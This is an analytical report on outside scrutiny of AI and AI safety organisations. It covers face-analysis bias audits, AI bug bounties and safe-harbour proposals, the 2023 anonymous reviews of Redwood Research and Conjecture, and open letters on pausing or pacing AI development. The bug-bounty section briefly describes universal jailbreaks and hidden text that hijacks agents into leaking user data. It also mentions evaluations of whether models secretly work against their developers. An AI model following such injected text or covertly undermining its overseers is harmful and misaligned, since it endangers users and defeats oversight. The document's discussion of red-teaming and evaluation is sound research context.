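The best evidence that the audit caused the improvement is that IBM and Microsoft publicly said they were responding to the study, and that IBM's update arrived just before the conference. The auditors had also named several competitors at once, hoping that none would want to be the last to fix the problem, and the result is consistent with that strategy having worked.

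The comparison can't separate the effect of the private notice from that of the publicity, because all three companies received both. IBM's speed suggests that the notice helped, since if IBM had started work only after the newspaper story, it would have had to finish within two weeks. Microsoft and Megvii, however, released nothing until more than four months after the story.

The flaw was also cheap to fix, because a face-analysis company can usually collect more varied photographs. Doing so made these products better overall, and total error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Once the companies knew about the flaw, they had good commercial reasons to do what the critics asked. The main burden fell on people outside the companies. IBM went on to build a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had no chance to agree to that use.

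### Amazon and the police

Amazon was harder to persuade, because its critics wanted it to stop selling its Rekognition software to police, an important customer. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published its own test of Rekognition, Amazon replied that society should not outlaw a technology because some people might abuse it. Amazon also disputed Raji and Buolamwini's findings, objecting that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, which is what police want such software for. In 2019 a group of AI researchers defended the audit in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

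Amazon's distinction was fair, since a product can do well at one task and badly at the other. But face recognition showed similar bias. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms from across the industry. Depending on the algorithm, they wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white.

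In June 2020 Amazon announced that it would suspend police use of Rekognition for at least a year. Other pressures contributed more to this decision than the audits did. Protests over racial injustice were taking place across the United States that month. IBM left the face-recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it, so Amazon would have stood out if it had done nothing. Cities including San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had already restricted the technology. The audits had been public for more than a year without persuading Amazon to suspend police use.

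The audits probably contributed indirectly. An ACLU letter from Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades, and so did letters that Kamala Harris, then a senator, sent to federal agencies. When the protests came, people who wanted Amazon to stop could already quote numbers from the audits.

### How software security handles flaws

The Gender Shades auditors borrowed their procedure from computer security, where it is called *coordinated disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, who checks it, decides how serious it is and starts on a repair. This delay protects users, because criminals could exploit a flaw published before it is fixed. The researcher then publishes at a deadline, whether or not the repair is ready, so that the maker can't put off publication indefinitely. Many companies also run a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for each valid report. OpenAI's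 security bounty rewarded 409 reports between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Security researchers took years to win legal protection for this work. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute people for testing computer security in good faith. But the policy does not clearly cover someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon. Buolamwini and Raji were among the first to study how bug bounties might apply to harms other than security flaws, in a report that the Algorithmic Justice League lists among its research.

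*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading developers' terms of service forbade most tests for sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. A suspension can also end other experiments that depend on the same account. Some researchers therefore chose milder topics, or shared a serious finding only with close contacts. Researchers also disagreed about whether to tell a company before publishing, and couldn't predict whether it would reply. Many thought that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes.

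Longpre and 22 colleagues asked developers for two promises. A *legal safe harbour* would be a commitment not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A *technical safe harbour* would protect their accounts from suspension. The second is harder to keep, because a researcher who asks a model for bomb-making instructions looks the same to the company as someone who wants to make a bomb. They suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could at least offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

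The Federation of American Scientists reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. The clearest result came before the letter, when OpenAI widened its own safe harbour to cover research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. This account comes from the campaigners themselves, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They had reason not to invent it, since OpenAI could have contradicted them and the change itself was public.

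### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Other developers moved slowly, although several had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard set of promises. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), a company that signs up agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own AI systems, to relax some of its terms of service for researchers, and to support them if somebody else sues. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it is voluntary, and neither Help Net Security nor CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls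 out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named a leading AI developer that had adopted it. CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over who tested their systems.

Both companies opened or updated bounties for safety flaws in March 2026. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets a model to answer a wide range of questions it should refuse. Anthropic wants jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. It gives accepted testers free access to a version of its latest model, which solves the problem of account suspensions for them.

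In return, testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part but may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic states that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. A decent argument for more secrecy about jailbreaks is that a method that extracts weapons information from one model might help somebody attack another. But a tester who needs consent to publish cannot enforce a deadline, and the deadline kept IBM, Microsoft and Megvii from suppressing the result.

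OpenAI (2026) set a different scope for its bounty. It pays for reports of flaws such as those that let hidden text hijack an AI agent and make it leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes general jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private contests for particular kinds. It may consider other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

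Developers give more access to evaluators they invite in. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI then signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the four can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, much more than Buolamwini and Gebru had. Apollo will examine whether models might secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.

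This is valuable, but it differs from protecting outsiders who report flaws uninvited. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. An evaluator who needs a company's permission for future evaluations has a reason to soften criticism. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the access that any customer could get.

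### From a defect to a strategy

In the face-analysis case, critics and companies could test the software on the same photographs and count its mistakes, but they could still disagree about the error rate. IBM announced a rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was more than 99% confident. Once both sides had explained their methods, anybody could see where the difference came from.

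Tests of general-purpose models are harder to interpret. Alex Mallen of the safety research group Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to learn much from a test about a model's behaviour outside the test setting. Disputes about a company's strategy are even harder to settle. No test could settle the critics' complaint that Mechanize would leave the world less time to make AI safe, and the complaint would not have qualified for OpenAI's bounty. The only complete remedy might have been to close the company.

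The waiting period is also less useful in a dispute over a company's strategy. It is mainly meant to give the maker time to repair a flaw before somebody exploits it. Publishing an argument against a company's strategy gives criminals nothing to exploit, and no company is likely to rethink its whole purpose in 52 days. Private notice can still catch factual mistakes, which is one reason to show the company a draft, but it also gives the company time to prepare its publicity.

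Critics can use more of this method if they focus on the parts of a developer's strategy that somebody can check. For example, checking whether a developer published the safety tests it had promised before releasing a model is almost as easy as counting mislabelled faces. A critic could check this for every large developer, warn them all of the publication date, name them all, and repeat the count a year later. Recording at the start how companies outside the audit were doing would give the second count a proper comparison. A company could still get full marks in such an audit while building something its critics think nobody should build.

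## Showing criticism to its target first: the 2023 reviews of Redwood Research and Conjecture

Critics of an organisation's research or management may also show it a draft before they publish, so that readers can see its answer next to the accusation. Journalists call this the *right of reply*. In 2023 an anonymous group tried it on two AI safety organisations. Around the same time, users of the Effective Altruism Forum were arguing about whether critics ought to do it at all. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many AI safety advocates come from it.)

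### The review of Redwood

The first review in the series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* appeared at the end of March 2023 under the account name Omega. The reviewers described themselves as two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, plus others who knew the San Francisco Bay Area community well. They thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, and they warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. They planned to cover organisations that received more than $10 million a year. They later explained that newcomers to the field tend to apply to the best-known places and rarely hear the criticism that experienced people share in private.

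Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. One Redwood board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and another was the foundation's co-chief executive. The reviewers suspected that these ties had helped Redwood get so much money so early.

The reviewers thought Redwood had produced too little for the money: two papers accepted at conferences and several projects that it had never written up. Its most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered roughly equal to a new PhD. They also compared Redwood with CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, which had less than a third of Redwood's funding and, in their view, more than a third of its output. But they noted that the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment, and that Redwood paid two to three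 times what academic labs pay. Salaries therefore explain much of the gap, which weakens the comparison unless Redwood could have paid less.

The most serious complaints were about how Redwood treated people. The reviewers had heard of trial periods that lasted up to four months, and of staff who lost their jobs, sometimes with little warning, after a personal setback made them less productive. Between five and ten people said that others in and around Constellation, the shared office Redwood ran, saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues. Readers could check the funding and publications themselves, but for these complaints they had to trust anonymous reviewers relaying anonymous sources.

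Redwood saw a draft of the review and sent corrections. The published version includes two of its disagreements. Redwood denied that its leaders gave low priority to work culture and diversity, and it considered causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a neural network works, more important than the paper the reviewers had praised.

Showing Redwood the draft first did not catch every error. On 31 March the reviewers withdrew a complaint about unwelcome flirting because their source told them the flirting had not happened at Constellation. They also reworded a passage that seemed to accuse a different office. Redwood could hardly have spotted the first mistake, since it didn't know who had complained or about what. Reviewers who rely on confidential sources need to show the final wording to those sources as well as to the target.

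The most useful exchange took place in the public comments after publication. Redwood had tried to train a language model never to write a passage in which somebody gets hurt, by searching for inputs that made it fail and training it on them. The model still failed on ordinary random inputs. The reviewers called this unsurprising, given a decade of similar failures elsewhere, and said a better literature search could have saved time and money. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised on the project, replied that anybody could say this about any ambitious project that failed. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had been slow to abandon approaches that weren't working. He also acknowledged that the team had once lost a few weeks to a difficulty already described in the literature. The reviewers then rewrote the passage to separate Redwood's choice of problem from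 how it had carried out the project.

Omega said the review took at least 50 hours to write, and afterwards wished that someone outside Redwood had also read the final draft.

### The review of Conjecture

The reviewers added that step for the second review, in June 2023. They sent a draft to Conjecture and asked a small group of experienced researchers from other organisations for comments. They included Conjecture's full reply in an appendix, followed by a list of what they had changed and where they still disagreed.

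Conjecture was a London AI safety startup that hoped to fund its work by selling products. Connor Leahy, its chief executive, had founded it with two others in late 2021. It had raised about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists, and had at least 22 employees. The reviewers judged that all its public research together fell below the standard of a single workshop paper. They said it had hired too fast, had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety, and reacted defensively to private criticism.

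They also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness, partly on public evidence. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he had claimed to have reproduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2, but his version turned out to be weaker than the smallest GPT-2 model. Leahy had already admitted this publicly and explained the errors behind it. The reviewers also pointed out that he had led EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released large models openly, and that the founder of Stability AI, a new company competing in the field, had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI.

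The reviewers' most serious accusation was that Leahy and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to funders and to government, and it was the one for which they published the least evidence. They cited one experienced researcher who recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. Otherwise they relied on sources who had asked for confidentiality, and they acknowledged that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond.

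Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. It complained that the reviewers had treated mistakes Leahy himself had admitted as signs of low integrity. It alleged that most of the content came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, and about 15 people who helped distribute the fund's money. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already written this. It attributed part of the hostility to a disagreement about strategy, because it opposed the leading companies' attempts to build superintelligence and criticised people in the movement who supported them. It offered a public debate and asked the reviewers to rewrite the piece as a set of questions.

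The reviewers refused to rewrite the draft, but they softened its tone, made it clearer that Leahy had admitted his mistakes, and removed a reference to one private conversation and some figures on Conjecture's growth plans. They denied the allegation about confidential material and said that more than 90% of the review came from public information and their own views. That figure doesn't rule out the use of confidential material, because they had formed those views partly in private conversations. Readers also can't judge what the reviewers removed, because they never saw the draft.

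### What the commenters changed

The advice not to work at Conjecture caused the longest argument. One commenter, who also had doubts about the company, said that such advice needed very strong evidence and that outsiders didn't have it. He argued that it was unfair to measure Conjecture's work against conference papers, since the company had labelled much of it as preliminary. He also asked how the reviewers knew that the investors cared mainly about profit, when people who had worked at Conjecture told him otherwise.

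Another commenter replied that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists wanted profit. He also asked why a warning against an employer should need more proof than a recommendation, since nobody objects when someone calls an organisation a great place to work without giving reasons. The first commenter came to agree that both should meet the same standard, though he still wanted more caveats.

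By 16 June the reviewers had revised their advice. They now said they would generally recommend most other AI safety organisations above Conjecture, and described the kind of person for whom it might still be the best option. They also explained more clearly how they judged research, added a section on the team's lack of experience, and urged readers to ask other people about the claims of misrepresentation. The public comments changed the main recommendation, while Conjecture's private reply had mostly changed the tone. The company might have achieved more in private if it had answered individual claims.

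In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it’s reception*, the non-technical author explained why the outside readers had not prevented these objections. The reviewers had chosen these readers partly because they were likely to disagree, but the readers shared background knowledge that ordinary Forum users lacked. The author had given up many weekends to the review, found the reaction painful, and regretted that Conjecture had not engaged more. A review of Anthropic was supposed to come next, and a commenter later wrote that they were sorry the series had not continued.

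The reviewers' anonymity caused a separate dispute. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* argued that an accused organisation should know who is accusing it and what the accuser stands to gain. It proposed that a small panel of trusted people check an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and biases. Its author was also using a throwaway account, and a commenter said this supported the reviewers' fear of reprisals. The author replied that they would gladly undergo such a check. A panel could catch a rival posing as a neutral expert. It would be less useful for checking the most damaging claims against Conjecture, which depended on what other people had said, unless its members could also speak to those people. In a field this small, many suitable panellists would know the target or share a funder with it.

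Neither review clearly changed the organization it criticized. By the reviewers' own account, Redwood's leaders were already changing who managed the research team and had begun trying to give two months' notice before dismissals. The movement's main funders had largely declined to fund Conjecture before the review advised against it.

### The case for showing a draft

In *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023), published the same week as the Redwood review, Jeff Kaufman argued that critics should usually show an organisation a draft before publishing. He wanted more criticism of organisations in the movement, but thought that without warning, their staff must either drop other work to reply over the weekend or reply late, when many readers have already lowered their opinion of the organisation and will never see the answer. He wrote that surprise gives the critic a tactical advantage, but that people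 who share a goal should not be trying to beat each other.

Kaufman thought a week's notice was normally enough, and that critics may refuse to edit anything, decline to argue in private, and turn down requests for further delay. He exempted urgent posts, as well as critics who feared retaliation or wanted no more contact with the organisation. When other users asked for an example of the harm caused by skipping this step, he pointed to a post whose author asked on what basis the charity Founders Pledge had paid $1.6 million to a consulting firm. The post read like an exposé of corruption, and its author later agreed that this impression would have been wrong.

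Another reason, according to the Forum's own guide for critics, is that people outside an organisation lack information about its work. Readers can check a disagreement with a published essay against the essay, but when a critic makes a claim about how managers treat their staff, readers can't tell whether the critic is missing something important. The guide suggests giving the organisation a week or two of notice. It also advises critics to say at the outset whether they are willing to change the draft and how many rounds of discussion they have time for, and it explains how to write to an organisation under a pseudonym.

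### The case against

Opponents worry most that some criticism will never be published. Kaufman accepted this drawback himself. He had written his post in one sitting, and he knew that he would never publish some of his posts if he had to wait a week. The loss is also hard to complain about, because a critic who says "I wouldn't have posted this if I'd had to contact them first" sounds lazy.

A staff member at another organisation in the field added that readers can trust the absence of bad news only if they expect bad news to come out. Suppose one organisation in five has a serious problem, critics publish 80% of such problems, and nobody publishes a false accusation. An uncriticised organisation then has about a 5% chance of having an unpublished serious problem. If the duty to send drafts deters half of those critics, the chance rises to 13%. Readers would have more reason to suspect every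 organisation, including the good ones. Advance notice could offset some of this harm by preventing false accusations, which the example leaves out.

Another objection is that misunderstandings are better corrected in public, because readers may share them. The exchange with Steinhardt supports this, and another case does too, in a way. A Forum user published a revision of an Open Philanthropy model without showing it to anyone there, and commenters immediately found a coding error that greatly changed the conclusions. The user now favours sending drafts first, but the case also shows how quickly public correction can work. Commenters could find the error because the calculation was public. They can't correct a claim about a private meeting in the same way.

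More seriously, the target may put pressure on the critic by drawing them into weeks of argument or trying to identify their sources. One user described an organisation that promised confidentiality and then forwarded the material to the person its author wanted to keep it from, though the user thought this was an honest mistake. Even a mild custom of showing criticism to its target first can do harm if readers start arguing about whether the critic gave enough notice and forget what the criticism was.

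### What organisations owe in return

Some users accepted the idea of giving organisations advance notice of criticism, but objected that the critic did the extra work while the organisation got most of the benefit. They wanted organisations to answer questions before anybody had spent dozens of hours on a polished post. In their experience, organisations responded quickly to finished public criticism but not to a simple question that might lead to criticism. They asked organisations to publicly promise a reasonable response time, and to repeat the promise whenever asking critics for notice.

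A question that takes a minute to ask may take a day to answer, and a finished draft at least shows that the critic cares about the answer. That is a good reason to limit the promise to short factual questions. It doesn't justify making the draft the first serious contact, because a critic who has spent 30 hours building an argument on a false premise will find it hard to abandon.

The Forum's moderators advise critics, in almost all cases, to contact the target before posting and to leave it enough time to reply alongside the post, but they do not require either. They have said they will not ban anyone or take down a post because a critic skipped this step, and they offer to contact the target on the critic's behalf. Their advice does not normally apply to comments under somebody else's post. They are most concerned with criticism that could damage a reputation if people read it without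 a reply. After a user asked whether they were creating a new rule, the moderators changed the word "norm" to "practice".

### A small startup and a large company

Most people in this debate had small charities and research groups in mind. The same arguments lead to different conclusions for a company that employs people to deal with critics.

| Argument | Ten-person startup | Company with a communications department |
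|---|---|---|
| Surprise forces staff to drop their work | Strong: the founder who has to reply also runs everything else | Weak: replying is somebody's job, though lawyers may slow it down |
| The target can correct factual mistakes | Strong: the person who knows the facts will probably read the draft | Mixed: a press officer may send back a prepared statement |
| Notice delays or deters criticism | Moderate: a week seldom matters, but volunteers may give up | Strong: critics may depend on the company for jobs or access to its models |
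| The target may put pressure on the critic | Moderate: in a small field the founder may know the critic's friends and funders | Strong: the company has lawyers, and contracts with many possible sources |
| Corrections belong in public | Weak for private facts: a false claim may cost it a grant before the correction arrives | Strong: it can reach a large audience whenever it likes |
| The target should answer early questions | Fair for short questions only | Strong: it can name a contact and promise a response time |

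A critic therefore has good reason to send a small startup the whole draft, unless there are signs it will retaliate. A large company should normally get a list of the factual claims about it and a chance to answer them, but it has little need to see the critic's argument in advance. Critics can skip even the list when they rely entirely on published documents. For example, the Forum's guide says that someone who thinks McDonald's should not serve meat has no duty to tell the company first.

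Advance notice helps readers when the target knows something they can't find out for themselves and its answer appears alongside the criticism. For example, readers couldn't find out for themselves what Conjecture had told its investors, but the company's reply did not address this. Notice mainly helps the target when the facts are already public, when the target uses the week to prepare its publicity, or when it persuades the critic to remove something true and embarrassing. A critic can't predict how a target will behave, but can limit the damage by fixing the publication date and keeping control of the text.

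### A procedure for critics

The following steps keep most of the benefit of notice at a modest cost in time.

1. Separate facts from judgements before writing to anyone. "Conjecture told investors that products came first" is a factual claim, while "its chief executive is not trustworthy" is a judgement that depends partly on it. Ask the target to correct the facts. It will naturally dispute the judgements, and the critic doesn't need its agreement.
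2. Ask the factual questions early, while the answers can still change the argument. The reviewers could have asked Conjecture how it described its balance of products and research to investors, without revealing who had complained. Allow about a week for an answer, and if none comes, say so in the published piece.
3. Send the draft, or the list of claims for a large company, with a publication date about a week away. State whether the text is still open to change and offer a single round of corrections. One short extension is reasonable if the person who knows the facts is on leave. Anyone who fears retaliation should skip this step and, if it is safe to do so, tell readers why.
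4. Publish the reply in full with the criticism, or link to it near the top if it is long. Conjecture's answer came in an appendix to a review whose main sections took 22 minutes to read, so many people probably never reached it.
5. Mark every later correction with its date, the old wording and the new. Treat factual changes made in response to the draft in the same way, unless the old wording would expose a source or repeat a false accusation against a named person.

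## Three open letters: the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2026 letter from AI employees

The organisers of an open letter usually accuse nobody, so they have less reason than an accuser to check facts with an organisation first. Their hardest choice is how much to ask for. If they demand a lot, the people whose names would most impress a developer tend not to sign, but if they ask for very little, those people may sign and then carry on as before. The organisers of these three letters made this choice differently.

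| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Addressee | All AI labs, then governments if the labs did not act quickly | Nobody in particular | The US government |
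| Signatories | More than 30,000 within a year, led by academics and executives of other companies | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 1,134 at launch, nearly all from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| Developers' response | None paused | Their leaders signed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| The request by December 2026 | Refused | Too vague to judge | No law or treaty on the pace of development |

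### Asking the labs to stop

The first letter is dated 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that the labs followed them.

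The organisers tried to hold OpenAI to its own words. The company had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems, and to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The letter's response was "We agree. That point is now."

The institute's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several nonprofits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign. Somebody then shared it on social media too early, and malicious users added the names of people who hadn't signed. The institute tightened its checks, but the false names had given sceptics a reason to doubt the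 list.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller developers, Stability AI and Conjecture. A few DeepMind researchers also signed. The institute's list of prominent supporters does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

The request was fairly easy to check, although nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a measure, so a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. It argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also believed the labs would privately like a pause but kept going because their rivals did, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure.

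The letter could not create such a commitment, however. Each lab could see that it would fall behind if it stopped first, and the others had not promised to follow. No lab paused. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute and organised the letter, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

The institute had more success in getting people to talk. Soon after publication, it said the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern", and it hoped to channel political will towards reforms that would take longer than six months. Half a year later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* said the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. By then Aguirre was placing his hopes in an upcoming British government summit, a shift that Axios called a subtle reframing of his original goal. The institute had talked about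 giving people a voice from the start, although its failure to win a pause gave it an obvious motive to stress that aim.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the authors had undermined their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. He accused them of "virtue signaling" and of claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. Hoffman had a commercial interest, but he also knew the developers they were addressing. Other critics complained that the signatories had exaggerated what language models could do, and so seemed to be promoting the companies they were trying to stop.

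Developers still engaged with the subject. Within ten weeks of the pause letter, the heads of three leading labs had signed a statement that described the danger more starkly. A different nonprofit had collected those signatures, so Hoffman may still have been right about the institute itself.

### A sentence the executives could sign

In a 22-word statement on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like work on pandemics and nuclear war. The center had left out nearly everything that a developer might refuse, and it did not ask anyone in particular to do anything.

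More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the extinction statement, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so it avoided the problem of false signatures.

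Its organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. They also wanted to create *common knowledge*, which exists when people know a fact and also know that the others know it. An engineer who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would laugh. If she sees their names on the list of signatories, and they know she has seen it, she can raise the subject without going first. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave a simpler reason in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

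A weak request suits this purpose. After May 2023, nobody could plausibly claim that only outsiders and eccentrics worried about extinction, and critics had a statement they could quote to the companies' own leaders.

But an executive reveals little about what he will do by signing a sentence that requires nothing of him. Suppose 90% of seriously worried executives would sign it, and 60% of the others would too. A signature would then raise the odds that an executive is seriously worried by half. If signing had meant promising a six-month pause, perhaps 20% of the worried executives and 1% of the others would have signed. Each signature would then have multiplied those odds by 20, but the organisers would have collected very few.

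Some researchers thought the statement was harmful because it served the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, the linguist Emily Bender called the statement a media stunt that made AI look more powerful than it was and distracted people from the harm AI was already doing, such as spreading bias and exploiting workers. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, said it shifted attention from data consent and false information to what suited the companies' business. Deborah Raji, who had measured the face-analysis companies' improvement after Gender Shades, asked why a problem had to threaten extinction to matter.

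The critics could point to Altman, who had suggested a week before the statement that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of its planned AI law. He was resisting an actual rule while endorsing a priority in general terms. This doesn't show that he was insincere, since someone can fear extinction and also think a particular law is bad. The charge of self-interest also fits Bengio and the other academics much less well than it fits the executives. But the critics had identified a real defect in the statement, which did not test the executives' sincerity in the obvious way, by asking them to accept a burdensome safeguard.

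### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing their successors. Capabilities might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said society might need more time, but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the means to slow them all at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

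The employees who signed the 2026 letter asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Many journalists missed this distinction. ABC11, a local station, carried a CNN report headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

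Employees signed through a website, by name or anonymously, and could add a personal comment. The organisers had collected most of the signatures before the launch. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of these 1,134 people, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. One OpenAI employee said that he had signed under his real name, but that the organisers thought it would be cooler to list him under his online name, roon. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

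In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi passed on a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Some signatories, such as recruiters and sales staff, do not build models. Almost nobody at Elon Musk's AI company seems to have signed, although Musk had signed the pause letter.

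These low percentages don't show that most employees disagreed, because some may never have seen the letter and others may not have wanted to put their views on a public list. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, which takes less courage than contradicting him.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately. OpenAI said AI progress might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

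Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed the letter, had reached these positions, or something close to them, before its launch. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, when it disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. Altman told reporters that he had discussed pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language.

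The letter also addressed a problem that the companies could not solve separately. Two developers might both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but one that slows down alone loses customers, investors and researchers. Each can also gain by carrying on if its rival slows down. Each therefore keeps going whatever it expects of its rival, unless somebody can check and enforce an agreement. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that automation would make a company that stopped alone fall further behind. A rival whose AI systems did all its research could make several months' progress during a one-month pause.

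Self-interest could also have led the companies to endorse the letter. The Trump administration had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, with few published rules. Companies in that position might well prefer an agreed international system to sudden orders from Washington, and endorsing the letter required no immediate sacrifice. Sceptics quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) repeated critics' 2023 objection that talk of an AI catastrophe distracts from present harms and may lead to rules that favour the largest companies.

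Four days before the employees' letter, Microsoft and other businesses published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Willison, 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon, to discourage the government from restricting such models on safety grounds. Anthropic published its own position instead of signing. OpenAI signed later. Because nobody had yet defined the tools for pacing, OpenAI could support both letters without explaining how a slowdown would apply to models already on thousands of other people's computers.

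### The price of agreement

The signatories of the employees' letter wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping AI altogether and promised to fight a permanent pause. A letter that called for a slowdown in 2026 would probably have lost Ball and the third signatory, and perhaps the companies' support.

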